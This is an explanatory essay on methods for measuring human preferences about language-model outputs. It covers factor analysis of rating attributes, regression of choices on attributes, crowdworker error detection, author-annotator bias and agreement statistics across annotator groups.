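When a study measures more than a few attributes, there are too many correlations to interpret one by one. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) faced this problem in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* when they designed HUMAINE, a leaderboard on which 23,404 people compared 28 models. To choose its attributes, they ran a pilot with 514 people selected to resemble the US population. Each person did six everyday tasks, such as planning meals or a trip to Europe, using a different model for each task, and rated every conversation on 30 metrics. Seven metrics were broad, such as trustworthiness, and most of the rest were parts of these, such as transparency.

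Thirty metrics have 435 pairwise correlations. *Factor analysis* is a way to find a few unobserved variables, called factors, that could have produced those correlations. If people's ratings of usefulness, effectiveness and comprehensiveness rise and fall together, one factor may explain all three.

Petrova and colleagues first checked that their data were suitable for factor analysis. Bartlett's test rejected the hypothesis that the metrics were all uncorrelated (p < 0.001). The Kaiser-Meyer-Olkin measure, which compares the correlations between metrics with those that remain after accounting for all the other metrics, was 0.931. It runs from 0 to 1, and a value near 1 means that the metrics share a lot of variation. These results support using factor analysis, but they are not evidence that people distinguish several attributes, because a single overall impression behind all 30 ratings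 would also produce good results on both checks.

Each factor has an *eigenvalue*, which measures how much variation it accounts for. A factor with an eigenvalue of 5 accounts for as much variation as five metrics. A common rule is to keep every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, because the others explain no more than a single metric does. Four factors met this threshold. The rule often keeps too many factors, and a stricter method would compare the eigenvalues with those from random data.

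Exploratory factor analysis then estimates how strongly each metric depends on each factor, without assuming in advance which metrics belong together. Petrova and colleagues tried three, four and five factors, and allowed the factors to correlate. With three or five factors, the factors appeared to explain more than 100% of the variation in some metrics. This impossible result, called a Heywood case, usually means that the model has the wrong number of factors or that some metrics are near duplicates. The four-factor version was more stable.

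In *confirmatory* factor analysis, researchers specify beforehand which metrics belong to which factor, then test how well that model fits the data. Petrova and colleagues had planned five factors: task effectiveness, communication quality, reasoning and understanding, adaptiveness, and trust and safety. The estimated correlation between task effectiveness and reasoning was 1.006.

### What a correlation above 1 means

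An estimated correlation between factors can exceed 1, even though no two sets of scores can correlate above 1. Much like Spearman's correction, it estimates what the correlation would be without random error in the metrics, and such estimates can be too high. In the earlier example, if the reliability of accuracy were 0.50 instead of 0.70, the corrected correlation would be 1.10.

The simplest explanation for 1.006 is that the true value is at or near 1 and sampling error pushed the estimate slightly above 1. People who thought a model reasoned well also thought it did the task well, so their ratings could not separate the two. Petrova and colleagues concluded that the factors were "empirically indistinguishable". A value above 1 can also come from a badly specified factor model, such as one that assigns a metric to one factor when it depends on two. In both cases, the planned five-factor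 model is not usable as it stands.

They settled on four attributes, which they chose for a balance between the statistics and concepts that made sense to them:

| Attribute | Items | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Core task performance and reasoning | 8 | 0.969 |
| Interaction fluidity and adaptiveness | 6 | 0.960 |
| Communication style and presentation | 6 | 0.893 |
| Trust, ethics and safety | 8 | 0.925 |

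Merging task performance with reasoning follows from the 1.006 estimate. Keeping adaptiveness separate is harder to justify, because Petrova and colleagues also write that task effectiveness, reasoning and adaptiveness seemed to form one closely related construct. They report no confirmatory test of the final four factors. The obvious next step would have been to fit that model to ratings from new people and compare it with simpler ones, including a single-factor model.

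The alphas do not show whether the scales measure different attributes. *Cronbach's alpha* (unrelated to Krippendorff's) measures how well the items in a scale go together. For k items with an average correlation of r, it is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), so an alpha of 0.969 for eight items implies an average correlation of about 0.80. If the core and fluidity items correlated at 0.80 within each scale but only 0.50 across them, pooling all 14 into one scale would still give an alpha of 0.96. A scale can therefore have a very high alpha even if it measures two attributes.

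A rater who scores every item from one overall impression will also produce a high alpha. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), LLM raters scored conversations on the items of a depression scale. Their median alpha was 0.91, but a rater's alpha had almost no correlation (0.02) with how well its scores identified depressed people.

The main HUMAINE study offers some evidence that its attributes differ. Grok 3 ranked second for core task performance but eighth for both communication and fluidity. Participants called a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, against 10% when choosing an overall winner, so they were not simply repeating their overall choice for every attribute. But with so many ties, the trust rankings rest on relatively few decisions. Probably few of the conversations gave participants a reason to think about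 safety.

A reanalysis of the PRISM dataset provides stronger evidence that people can tell attributes apart. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared what 1,396 participants said they valued in an AI with their ratings of its answers. For each of 21 models, they averaged other participants' opinions of it on seven attributes. These averages were strongly correlated, since people who liked a model's answers tended to like them in every respect. Even so, participants who put more weight on an attribute gave higher ratings to the models that others thought strong on it. The average coefficient for this association was 0.93, and it fell to −0.06 when Chen and colleagues paired each priority with the wrong attribute. After they removed the quality common to all seven attributes, the coefficient was 0.29, still clearly above zero, so the attributes were partly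 distinct even though a general impression dominated.

### Regressing preferences on attributes

Attributes can be distinct and still have little to do with which response people prefer. The usual way to investigate this is to predict the preference from the attribute scores. For pairwise comparisons the standard tool is logistic regression:

log(P(A) / P(B)) = b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ

P(A) is the probability that the rater chooses response A, and each d is A's score on an attribute minus B's. Each w is that attribute's weight, and b accounts for any tendency to choose the first response. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.8 and clarity 0.4. If A scores one point higher for accuracy and one point lower for clarity, and b is zero, the log-odds are 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The odds of choosing A are then e^0.4, or about 1.5 to 1, a probability of about 60%.

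When two attributes are correlated, few comparisons differ on one but not the other, so it is hard to estimate a separate weight for each. If the differences in accuracy and clarity correlate at 0.93, the standard error of each weight is about 2.7 times what it would be with no correlation, and getting the same precision would take more than seven times as many comparisons. The model may still predict choices very well, because many different combinations of weights give almost the same predictions. *DSArena* (2026), a study of 2,038 comparisons between data-analysis agents, enters nine measured features one at a time and then all together. If a feature's weight shrinks sharply in the joint model, its weight when entered alone probably reflected the effects of other features correlated with it.

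Attributes also differ in how reliably raters score them, which causes a related problem that more data will not solve. For example, true accuracy and true clarity might correlate at 0.8, while raters score accuracy with a reliability of 0.5 and clarity with a reliability of 0.9. If people's preferences depended only on true accuracy, an ordinary linear regression would still give clarity about 27% more weight than accuracy, because the clarity scores correlate more strongly with true accuracy than the noisy accuracy scores do. A low weight for an attribute that raters find hard to judge is therefore weak evidence that people do not care about it.

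Regression can also show how much the chosen attributes leave unexplained. Chen and colleagues predicted 29,347 ratings, on a scale of 1 to 100, from twelve automatically measured text features. Length had the largest weight. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others in its conversation scored 5.6 points higher, other things being equal, compared with 3.7 points for the same increase in relevance to the prompt. The model that wrote each answer and the answer's position on the screen explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations, and adding all twelve features raised this to 25.6%. Some of the remaining variation is inconsistency that no attribute could explain.

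### The "Gold Standard" experiments

An early and influential study of what preference scores leave out is by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They defined ten types of error that raters could mark as present or absent:

- harmful content
- poor grammar or spelling
- acting beyond the scope of a chatbot
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- wrong format
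- irrelevance
- factual error
- inconsistency with the request
- self-contradiction

Crowdworkers checked 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for these errors. Four models of the time had written most of the texts, and the rest were human reference texts. A different group of crowdworkers scored the same texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality, using whatever criteria they liked. Using separate groups was a good decision, because checking for errors changed how people judged quality. When Hosking and colleagues also asked the error-checkers for an overall score, it correlated more strongly with almost every type of error than the other group's scores did.

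Hosking and colleagues then predicted the overall scores from the errors with *Lasso* regression, which penalises large weights and sets weak ones to zero. Six of the ten error types kept a nonzero weight, and refusal had the largest. Factual errors and inconsistency with the request had much smaller weights, so they concluded that a single preference score under-represents both. The weights barely changed when they left out each error type in turn, so correlation between the errors was probably not a serious problem.

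The four zero weights mean very little. Hosking and colleagues point out that these errors were also the rarest, and crowdworkers marked only two or three of the 900 outputs as harmful. The penalty also reduces the weights of rare errors most. With the usual software settings, it takes roughly 0.01/(p(1 − p)) off each weight, where p is the share of outputs with the error. An error found in 1% of outputs would have to lower the score by more than a full point to get any weight. For factual errors, found in 6% of outputs, the penalty would take off only 0.18 points, so it does not explain their small weight.

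Unreliable labels might partly explain the small weight of factual errors in preference scores. Agreement between crowdworkers, measured with Gwet's AC1, was 0.94 for refusal and 0.64 for factual errors. Refusals are easy to see, but finding a false claim takes research. The small weight could mean that people do not mind false claims, that they do not notice them, or that the error-checkers missed many of them. In either of the first two cases, preference scores would be equally poor at detecting falsehoods.

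To catch inattentive raters, Hosking and colleagues also included some pairs in which one response was the same model's answer to a different prompt. Over 97% of the time, raters correctly scored the mismatched response lower overall. These pairs also tested discriminant validity. As expected, the mismatched responses lost marks for relevance and for inconsistency with the request, but not for repetition, refusal or format. However, raters also found more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although neither depends on the prompt.

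The instructions told raters to judge factual accuracy "regardless of what the request said", and gave the example of a response that is correct but irrelevant. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters formed a first impression and let it affect their other judgements. In some cases, raters may instead have marked a response as false because it described the wrong product and they had just read the specification of the right one.

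For the next experiment they added hidden instructions that told the models to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Other instructions asked for simple or complex language. The researchers labelled 300 of the resulting 1,500 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates. These are the shares of outputs with factual errors, leaving out refusals:

| Tone requested | Errors found by crowdworkers | Errors found by the researchers |
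|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, where the researchers found the most. The crowdworkers' error rate was over half the researchers' rate for cautious outputs, but only about a tenth of it for assertive ones. The researchers' rates are rough because each appears to come from only 50 to 60 outputs, and the rise from 12.5% for cautious outputs to 24.6% for assertive ones could be chance. It is much less likely that the assertive outputs really had a third as many errors as the cautious ones, as the crowdworkers reported. Language complexity had little effect on how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported.

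### Why a deliberate change is a better test than a correlation

In the same data, ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that this could mean that people prefer assertive answers, or that they describe answers they already like as assertive. Another possible explanation is that better models write more confidently. Deliberately varying the tone rules out some of these explanations, because the researchers chose the tone before anyone rated the answers.

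Chen and colleagues' results have the same ambiguity. Participants perceived longer answers as more factual. They may have mistaken length for accuracy, or they may have applied the definition correctly, since the survey item read "factual and informative" and longer answers are usually more informative.

A deliberate change is only as good as its control over everything else. The cautious instruction raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the cautious outputs also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. It is cleaner to edit a finished response so that one property changes, and then show each version to different raters. For assertiveness and factual accuracy, two edits are enough to test both definitions:

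| Edit | Assertiveness score should | Accuracy score should |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hedges but keep every claim | rise | stay the same |
| Replace a correct date with a wrong one | stay the same | fall |

If removing hedges raises the accuracy score, raters are mixing up the two attributes, and the definition of accuracy needs to warn them about tone. If the wrong date doesn't change the accuracy score, raters are not checking facts, and rewording the definition will probably not help. A correlation between the two scores would not distinguish these two problems. Removing hedges requires some care because it can change the claim. "This may cause drowsiness" and "this causes drowsiness" are different statements, and one may be true while the other is false.

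### Checking attribute weights against human ratings

*PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) used edited text on a large scale. It predicts which of two Reddit comments got more votes, using 19 attributes such as humour, verbosity and security. A language model rewrote comments at five levels of each attribute, and smaller models learned to tell the levels apart with at least 98% accuracy. Each rewrite was supposed to change only one attribute, but in the published example for supportiveness, the least supportive version is an angry rant about three times as long as the neutral one. A smaller model could score well on such pairs partly by measuring length or anger.

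The system gives each attribute a weight for each Reddit community, and the researchers checked some of these weights for r/AskHistorians, a forum with strict standards for answers. Four annotators compared 100 pairs of comments on each of three attributes, and the researchers correlated the majority ratings with the community's votes. The correlation was 0.10 for stimulation, which the system weighted highly, and −0.04 for security and −0.06 for power, which it weighted low. The researchers measured verbosity, another highly weighted attribute, by counting characters instead of asking annotators, and found a correlation of 0.12.

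They present this as validation of the weights, but the check is too small for that. With 100 pairs, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.10 runs from about −0.10 to 0.29, which includes the values for security and power. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.10 would take nearly 800 pairs. The weights also have no sign. They measure how much the system uses an attribute, so a community that strongly dislikes an attribute could give it a high weight too. A better check would compare the absolute values of the correlations, and there power (−0.06) is not far behind stimulation (0.10).

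### Can overall preferences validate an attribute score?

Many benchmarks use an LLM judge to score reports on several attributes, then test the judge by comparing its scores with people's overall preferences. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* examines this practice for ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of long answers to computer science questions. The benchmark's judge scores four attributes: answer recall (how much of the necessary content a report covers), answer relevance (how much of the report is on topic), citation precision (how many citations support their claims), and citation recall (how many claims have full support).

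Experts ranked reports by overall preference, and in two smaller exercises they also rated each attribute. In one exercise, four experts picked existing questions close to their field. In the other, five experts wrote questions about their own research. The table gives the share of pairs on which the LLM judge's attribute score favoured the same report as the experts did, counting ties:

| Judge's score | Existing questions: overall preference | Existing questions: same attribute | Own questions: overall preference | Own questions: same attribute |
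|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer relevance | 32% | 43% | 23% | 55% |
| Answer recall | 25% | 58% | 25% | 60% |
| Citation precision | 53% | 50% | 49% | 51% |
| Citation recall | 43% | 63% | 49% | 53% |

The answer recall score matches the experts' overall preferences about as often as random guessing among three outcomes (either answer wins, or they tie), but it matches their ratings of recall more than twice as often. So the score was measuring something close to recall, while the experts' preferences depended largely on other things. Comparing the score only with overall preferences would make it look useless. Conversely, a score that measures its attribute badly could still match preferences if it happened to follow length or general polish.

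The exercises had only 60 and 75 pairs, so differences of ten points are within the margin of error, and the apparent drop for citation precision on existing questions is not evidence of a real difference. The experts and the judge also chose separately which claims to check, which put the citation scores at a disadvantage. When both checked the same claims, they agreed in 75% of cases on precision and 69% on recall. The researchers recommend validating system rankings against overall preferences, and attribute scores against ratings of the same attribute.

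They also found that the experts weighted the attributes differently. One expert's preferences most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and recall, and another's followed citation recall and relevance. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a small test in which seven people judged 23 pairs of responses. Any two of them agreed on 92% of the attribute comparisons but on only 62% of the overall winners. Itzhak and colleagues saw the reverse on ordinary prompts, where students agreed about the winner but not about the reasons. Cao and colleagues picked nearly all of their pairs because language models disagreed about the winner, which probably also lowered people's agreement on the overall winner.

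Cao and colleagues ran a much larger test with 21 LLM judges and 87 attributes. Even when they fitted every judge's choices to the same attribute scores, the weights of two judges correlated at only 0.58 on average. If people differ as much, a regression that pools all raters produces average weights that may not describe any of them. A study with enough comparisons per person can fit each person's weights separately and report how much they vary.

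## What is lost when a study's authors annotate its data

A study's authors are often the easiest raters to find and sometimes the best qualified. But they may agree for reasons that don't apply to other raters, such as having planned the study together or hoping for the same result. A high kappa between authors is therefore weaker evidence than the same kappa between strangers.

### How common the practice is

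*The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean et al., 2023) reviews 50 papers that used human feedback to steer language models. At least 13 used their own authors for some task, usually to prepare material such as prompts, starter questions or ethical scenarios. Authors judged model outputs in only three. The review also describes a paper in which two authors gave the feedback for training a model and two others evaluated the result. This kept anyone from grading a model trained on their own opinions, but all four had a stake in the paper.

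*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 284 papers from language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 that used people to judge long texts written by models. Of the papers that gave some information about their raters, 13% used authors, 31% used students and 50% used people described as domain experts. Since 29% of the papers gave no such information, the confirmed share with author-annotators is about 9% of all 284. The true share is probably higher, because some of that 29% must have used authors too.

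*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. Authors served as annotators less often, and crowdworkers more often, in papers on subjective or social topics such as hate speech, political stance and humour, where the authors' personal views would matter most.

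### Why authors may agree more than outsiders would

People who have planned a study together know what they mean by a good response before they write any instructions, and they leave some of that knowledge out of what they write. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early OpenAI project that trained models on comparisons by hired labellers. The labellers received short written instructions and dozens of comparisons that the authors had labelled. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions alone "do not completely define the task".

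The next OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), gave labellers longer instructions, which listed six qualities of a good summary roughly in order of importance. It still left them to "pick up through practice and feedback" how to trade one quality against another, and the feedback came from the researchers. When authors do all the labelling themselves, nobody has to pass this knowledge on. Their agreement then looks like evidence of a clear definition, although the six pairs who followed LEAP showed how differently people can read the same definition. Outsiders often cannot check the guidelines, which the papers in Kunilovskaya and colleagues' sample released for only 34% of tasks.

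Discussion before the final labels has a larger effect on agreement. Stiennon and colleagues compared pairs of summaries themselves and agreed 73% of the time on the main subset, with a standard error of 4 points. The rate ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest. Agreement was about 95% on comparisons they had discussed.

Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback*, advise caution about the 95% figure because people in groups tend to conform. They cite the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, who in the 1930s asked people in a dark room how far a point of light had moved. The light did not move, but people who heard each other's estimates converged on a shared answer.

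Discussion can also correct mistakes. If one researcher overlooks that a summary has swapped two people's names, a colleague can point this out and improve the label. Kunilovskaya and colleagues expect labels settled by discussion to be closer to the truth than separate ones for this reason. The 95% can't show whether discussion corrected mistakes or made the researchers conform, because both raise agreement. To test this, a researcher who missed the discussion could label the same comparisons. If the discussion corrected mistakes, the settled labels should match this researcher's labels more often than the original ones did.

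Agreement measured before raters discuss their differences is useful, even though Mei and colleagues suggest that a study may not need to report agreement if discussion resolves those differences. Kunilovskaya and colleagues report that at least two people separately labelled each paper in their manual sample and agreed on 79% of entries, with an alpha of 0.585, before settling the rest.

Authors also know what the study is meant to show, and they may know which system wrote each response. This knowledge can raise agreement while distorting the result. Suppose two outside raters compare 100 pairs of responses, each with one from a new model and one from an old model. On 60 pairs the winner is obvious, and each model wins 30. The other 40 are so close that both raters choose at random. Now suppose two authors who built the new model label the same pairs, knowing which responses came from it.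 They judge the obvious pairs correctly, but each gives the new model 80% of the close ones.

| | Outside raters | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 80% | 87% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| New model's win rate | 50% | 62% |

This can happen even when the authors are honest, if they resolve doubts in the same direction. A reader who takes high agreement as a sign of careful work would trust the biased result more than the unbiased one.

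Authors who write a definition and then confirm that it works are partly checking their own opinion. In the audit by Mei and colleagues, two lead authors helped write the questions for reading the papers. On five papers, three other team members matched the leads' agreed answers on 81% of yes-or-no questions, or 73% according to a later passage. This is evidence that the leads taught the others to read papers as they did. If the leads had misunderstood what counts as reporting a rater's background, everyone they trained could have made the same mistake, and agreement would have been just as high.

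Hiring raters does not prevent this if the authors select raters who agree with them. Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and they kept only labellers who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers. On the main subset, these labellers matched a researcher 77% of the time, slightly more often than one researcher matched another, although the difference is within the margin of error. The process suited the goal of hiring people who could apply the researchers' standard at scale, but it provides no evidence that other readers share that standard.

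Finally, authors tend to have similar backgrounds, so they may share the biases that James warns about. Hagendorff and Fabi note that what people consider important in a text depends on who they are, and that this applies to researchers as much as to the annotators they hire.

### What blinding removes

Blinding usually means hiding which system wrote each response and showing the responses in random order. It deals with only one of these problems directly:

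| Why authors agree | Does hiding system names remove it? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| They share an understanding that is not in the instructions | No | Raters who have only the written definition |
| They discussed the items | No | Separate labels, saved before any discussion |
| They know which system wrote a response | Yes, unless they recognise its style | Checking whether raters can guess the system |
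| They know the hypothesis | Only in part | Raters who do not know what the study predicts |
| They wrote the definition they are confirming | No | A separate measure of the attribute, or edits with a known effect |
| They have similar backgrounds | No | Raters from other fields, or the intended users |

Even the one "yes" in the table is uncertain, because authors have often read hundreds of their own model's outputs. The main news summariser that Ziegler and colleagues trained copied whole sentences from the article 98% of the time, so anyone who had worked on it could have recognised its summaries without seeing the model's name.

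Outside raters may also recognise a style. In *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), thirteen people with graduate training in computer science compared human-written research papers with papers written by a language model, without being told which was which. Two people judged each of 15 pairs. Raters preferred the human paper in 17 of the 30 judgements and the model's in 10, and called 3 ties. But the model's papers were generally shorter and had a more varied vocabulary, so some raters may have guessed which were which. Researchers could check this by asking raters to name the likely author after each judgement. If raters are right much more often than chance, the blinding has failed.

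Hiding names is even less effective when the hypothesis concerns something visible in the text. An author who expects assertive answers to contain more factual errors can see which answers are assertive. The best protection is to have someone who has not heard the prediction check the facts.

### How authors compare with hired labellers

Ziegler and colleagues measured agreement within and between the two groups. Each item had four options, and the rater picked the best, so two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time. In one task the options were continuations of a story, and the rater chose the most positive and happy one. In the other they were summaries of a post on Reddit, a discussion website. Two authors labelled 100 items from each task that five hired labellers had already judged. The margins are as published:

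| Who is compared | Sentiment | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two authors | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |
| An author and a labeller | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 |
| Two labellers | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 |

These figures come from an appendix. In the main text, authors agreed with labellers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. The appendix lists those figures for two labellers, so the main text probably quotes the wrong row.

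The authors agreed with each other far more than the labellers did, and about equally on both tasks. They may have been more careful, or they may have shared a standard the labellers did not know about. The middle row helps distinguish these explanations. On sentiment, an author and a labeller agreed slightly more often than two labellers did, as one would expect if everyone was looking for the same thing and the labellers made more mistakes. On summaries, labellers agreed with each other more often than with the authors. Mistakes alone would not produce this, because replacing one labeller with a more accurate author should raise agreement.

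### Separating noise from a difference in judgement

Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, provide a way to put a number on this distinction. They first calculate chance-corrected agreement between two pools, pairing each rater only with raters from the other pool. Careless labelling in either pool lowers this figure even when both pools apply the same standard. To allow for that, they divide it by the geometric mean of the agreement within each pool:

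normalised agreement = agreement between pools / √(agreement within pool 1 × agreement within pool 2)

All three quantities on the right are corrected for chance. A result near 1 means people in different pools agree about as well as their consistency within pools allows. A result well below 1 means the pools apply different standards. The formula is Spearman's correction from the previous section, with agreement in place of correlation. Wong and colleagues applied both formulas to four million judgements of facial expressions by raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur, and the results correlated at 0.99. Their version also works with unordered labels and missing labels.

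A simple model shows why the formula uses a geometric mean. Suppose each author can see which option is best on a share *a* of the items and guesses on the rest, while each labeller can see it on a share *b*. If each person's ability to see the answer is independent of the others', two authors both see it on a share *a*² of the items, two labellers on *b*², and an author and a labeller on *ab*. These shares equal the chance-corrected agreements, because any other match is due to chance. The geometric mean of *a*² and *b*² is *ab*, so the normalised agreement is exactly 1, however poor the labellers are.

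Neither research team applied the formula to the OpenAI figures, but the published percentages are enough for a rough calculation. With chance agreement of 25%, the 62% agreement between authors on sentiment becomes (0.62 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.49. The other values follow in the same way:

| Chance-corrected agreement | Sentiment | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two authors | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Two labellers | 0.17 | 0.28 |
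| An author and a labeller | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Normalised agreement between pools | 0.87 | 0.47 |

If authors and labellers had shared a standard for sentiment, they would have agreed on about 47% of items. They agreed on 44%, so most of the gap between the pools comes from noise in the labellers' answers. For summaries, a shared standard would have produced about 52% agreement, but they agreed on 38%, and most of that shortfall comes from a difference in judgement.

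These results are imprecise. If the published margins are standard errors, a rough 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to above 1 for sentiment and from about 0.1 to 0.8 for summaries. The data are good evidence that the two groups judged summaries differently, but they do not establish that the groups shared a standard for sentiment, or that the difference between the two tasks is real.

Ziegler and colleagues had other reasons to suspect that they and their labellers judged summaries differently. The labellers preferred the trained model's Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. The instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and the model copied a great deal. The researchers think some labellers just checked whether a summary's sentences appeared in the original, a quick way to confirm accuracy.

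The two problems need different solutions. Collecting more labels per item reduces noise, so it would probably have brought the sentiment labels closer to the authors' view. For summaries, it would mainly have produced a more precise estimate of what the labellers preferred. Stiennon and colleagues instead trained their labellers closely, with a shared chat room, regular feedback and occasional video calls about disagreements. In their final evaluations, labellers agreed with researchers 73% of the time, and with each other equally often. If the researchers' 73% agreement with each other also holds for those comparisons, the normalised agreement is 1. After this training, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, which is the rise that Gooding and colleagues cite.

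A normalised agreement of 1 does not mean that either pool is right, since two pools that both favour long answers would score well. A low value does not identify which pool has the better standard, because the formula treats them equally. The OpenAI researchers assumed that their own standard was correct, which is reasonable for a rule such as "do not invent facts" but harder to justify for how much detail a summary should include.

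### What can be said for author-annotators

One argument for using authors as annotators is that they try harder and notice more. Hosking and colleagues found many factual errors in assertive texts that crowdworkers had missed. Ziegler and colleagues regularly labelled outputs themselves because they knew they would attempt the task honestly. But they felt "epistemically uneasy" about publishing the results, so nearly all the human judgements they reported came from labellers whose standard they trusted less.

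They made one exception, for whether summaries were accurate. They checked 30 summaries from each model on each of two datasets:

| Model | Accurate Reddit summaries | Accurate news summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Trained on human-written summaries | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Trained on labellers' choices | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Trained on both | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

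Author labels are easiest to defend on questions like whether a post supports a statement, because the answer is mostly a matter of fact and another person can check it. The gap between 8 and 26 is much too large to come from leniency on a few borderline cases. The authors could still have searched some models' summaries harder than others, or missed errors in all of them. Publishing each false statement with the passage that contradicts it would let readers check for false alarms. To find missed errors, an outside rater would have to read some of the summaries that the authors marked as accurate.

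Another argument is that the authors may be the leading experts available. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) chose three of their own team as expert raters. Two are senior professors of communication, and the third is a junior scholar who trained with one of them. They rated conversations from four datasets, in which one person describes a personal problem and another offers support. Each dataset had its own attributes, such as whether the supporter gave unsolicited advice. Each expert rated 50 conversations per dataset. With 21 attributes across the four datasets, that made 1,050 ratings per expert, but the kappa for any one attribute rests on only 50 conversations.

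The design avoids several of the problems described above. The experts rated separately, without the usual practice rounds to raise agreement, and the two researchers who conceived the study did not rate. Three of the four sets of attributes came from earlier work by other teams. Shared training also seems to have made little difference. The three pairs of experts had weighted kappas of 0.54, 0.55 and 0.59, averaged over the 21 attributes, so whichever pair had trained together agreed at most slightly more than the others.

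The median weighted kappa between experts was 0.58, compared with 0.33 between the experts' median rating and the crowdworkers' average. The discussion section gives 0.20 for the crowdworkers, but the figures for the separate attributes have a median of 0.33. Some of the crowdworkers' ratings look careless or confused. In one conversation the supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone has. Of four crowdworkers, one called it dismissive, and the others called it validating, encouraging and understanding.

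But experts can agree with each other and still be wrong. In one dataset, raters estimated how much a response would make the person with the problem feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. The people with the problems had also reported how they felt. On these six attributes, pairs of experts had kappas of 0.39 to 0.69 with each other, but the experts' ratings matched the people's own reports with a median kappa of 0.11. Crowdworkers' ratings matched those reports better, with a median kappa of 0.33.

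Kumar and colleagues suggest that politeness may explain this result. People seeking support and crowdworkers may both rate generously, which would make their ratings similar even if the crowdworkers had no real insight. This is plausible because the crowdworkers' average was higher than the experts' on 18 of the 21 attributes, and weighted kappa falls when one group rates everything higher. A rank correlation would help settle the question because it ignores differences in overall generosity. If the experts ranked the responses in the same order as the people who received them, the two groups would differ mainly in how they used the rating scale. Otherwise, the experts may have been measuring whether a response followed the principles of good communication rather than whether it made someone feel understood.

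Expert labels can also make a model look better when researchers use them to instruct it. The LLM judge in this study reached a median kappa of 0.60 with the experts, well above the crowdworkers' agreement with them. Its prompt contained the team's interpretation of the research on empathy and three examples per dataset with the experts' scores. The crowdworkers had not seen those scores. The comparison is good evidence that a model can learn to apply these experts' standard, but it overstates the advantage the model would have over people given the same guidance.

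A third argument applies to companies that build a single product. hamel.dev's *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025) recommends that most small and medium-sized companies appoint one domain expert as a "benevolent dictator" over quality. The expert might be a psychologist for a mental health chatbot or a lawyer for a contract analysis tool. They can listen to colleagues but make the final decision, which avoids long arguments over individual labels. A company that feels it needs five experts to judge one interaction may have made its product too broad. Larger organisations that work in several fields or cultures may need more than one rater, and should then measure agreement between the raters.

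This advice makes sense because the company is choosing a standard, and somebody has to do that. An editor likewise chooses a magazine's style without claiming that all readers share it. The choice can still be bad for the product, and only customers can show that. The argument does not apply to a research paper's claim that people prefer one model to another, because that claim is about people in general.

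With only one expert, the company also loses the most obvious sign of unreliable labels, which is disagreement between annotators. It can still check whether the expert gives repeated items the same labels.

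## What happens when a different group annotates the same items

Having two separate groups judge the same items is the most direct way to find out how much a label depends on who gave it. Few preference datasets allow this, but Jha analysed two that do in *Whose Gold?*.

In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of responses from six models. Jha sorted their judgements into three labels: the first response wins, the second wins, or they tie. The main analysis covers the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other.

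The other is MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Its two groups of annotators are the benchmark's own authors and experts they recruited. Jha compared them on 246 items where neither group was split.

| | MultiPref | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Experts and crowdworkers | Benchmark authors and recruited experts |
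| Items | 2,885 | 246 |
| Groups gave different labels | 23.6% | 30.5% |
| Groups named opposite winners | 9.2% | 8.5% |
| Models that changed rank | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

When the labels differed but the winners were not opposite, one group had called a tie and the other had chosen a winner.

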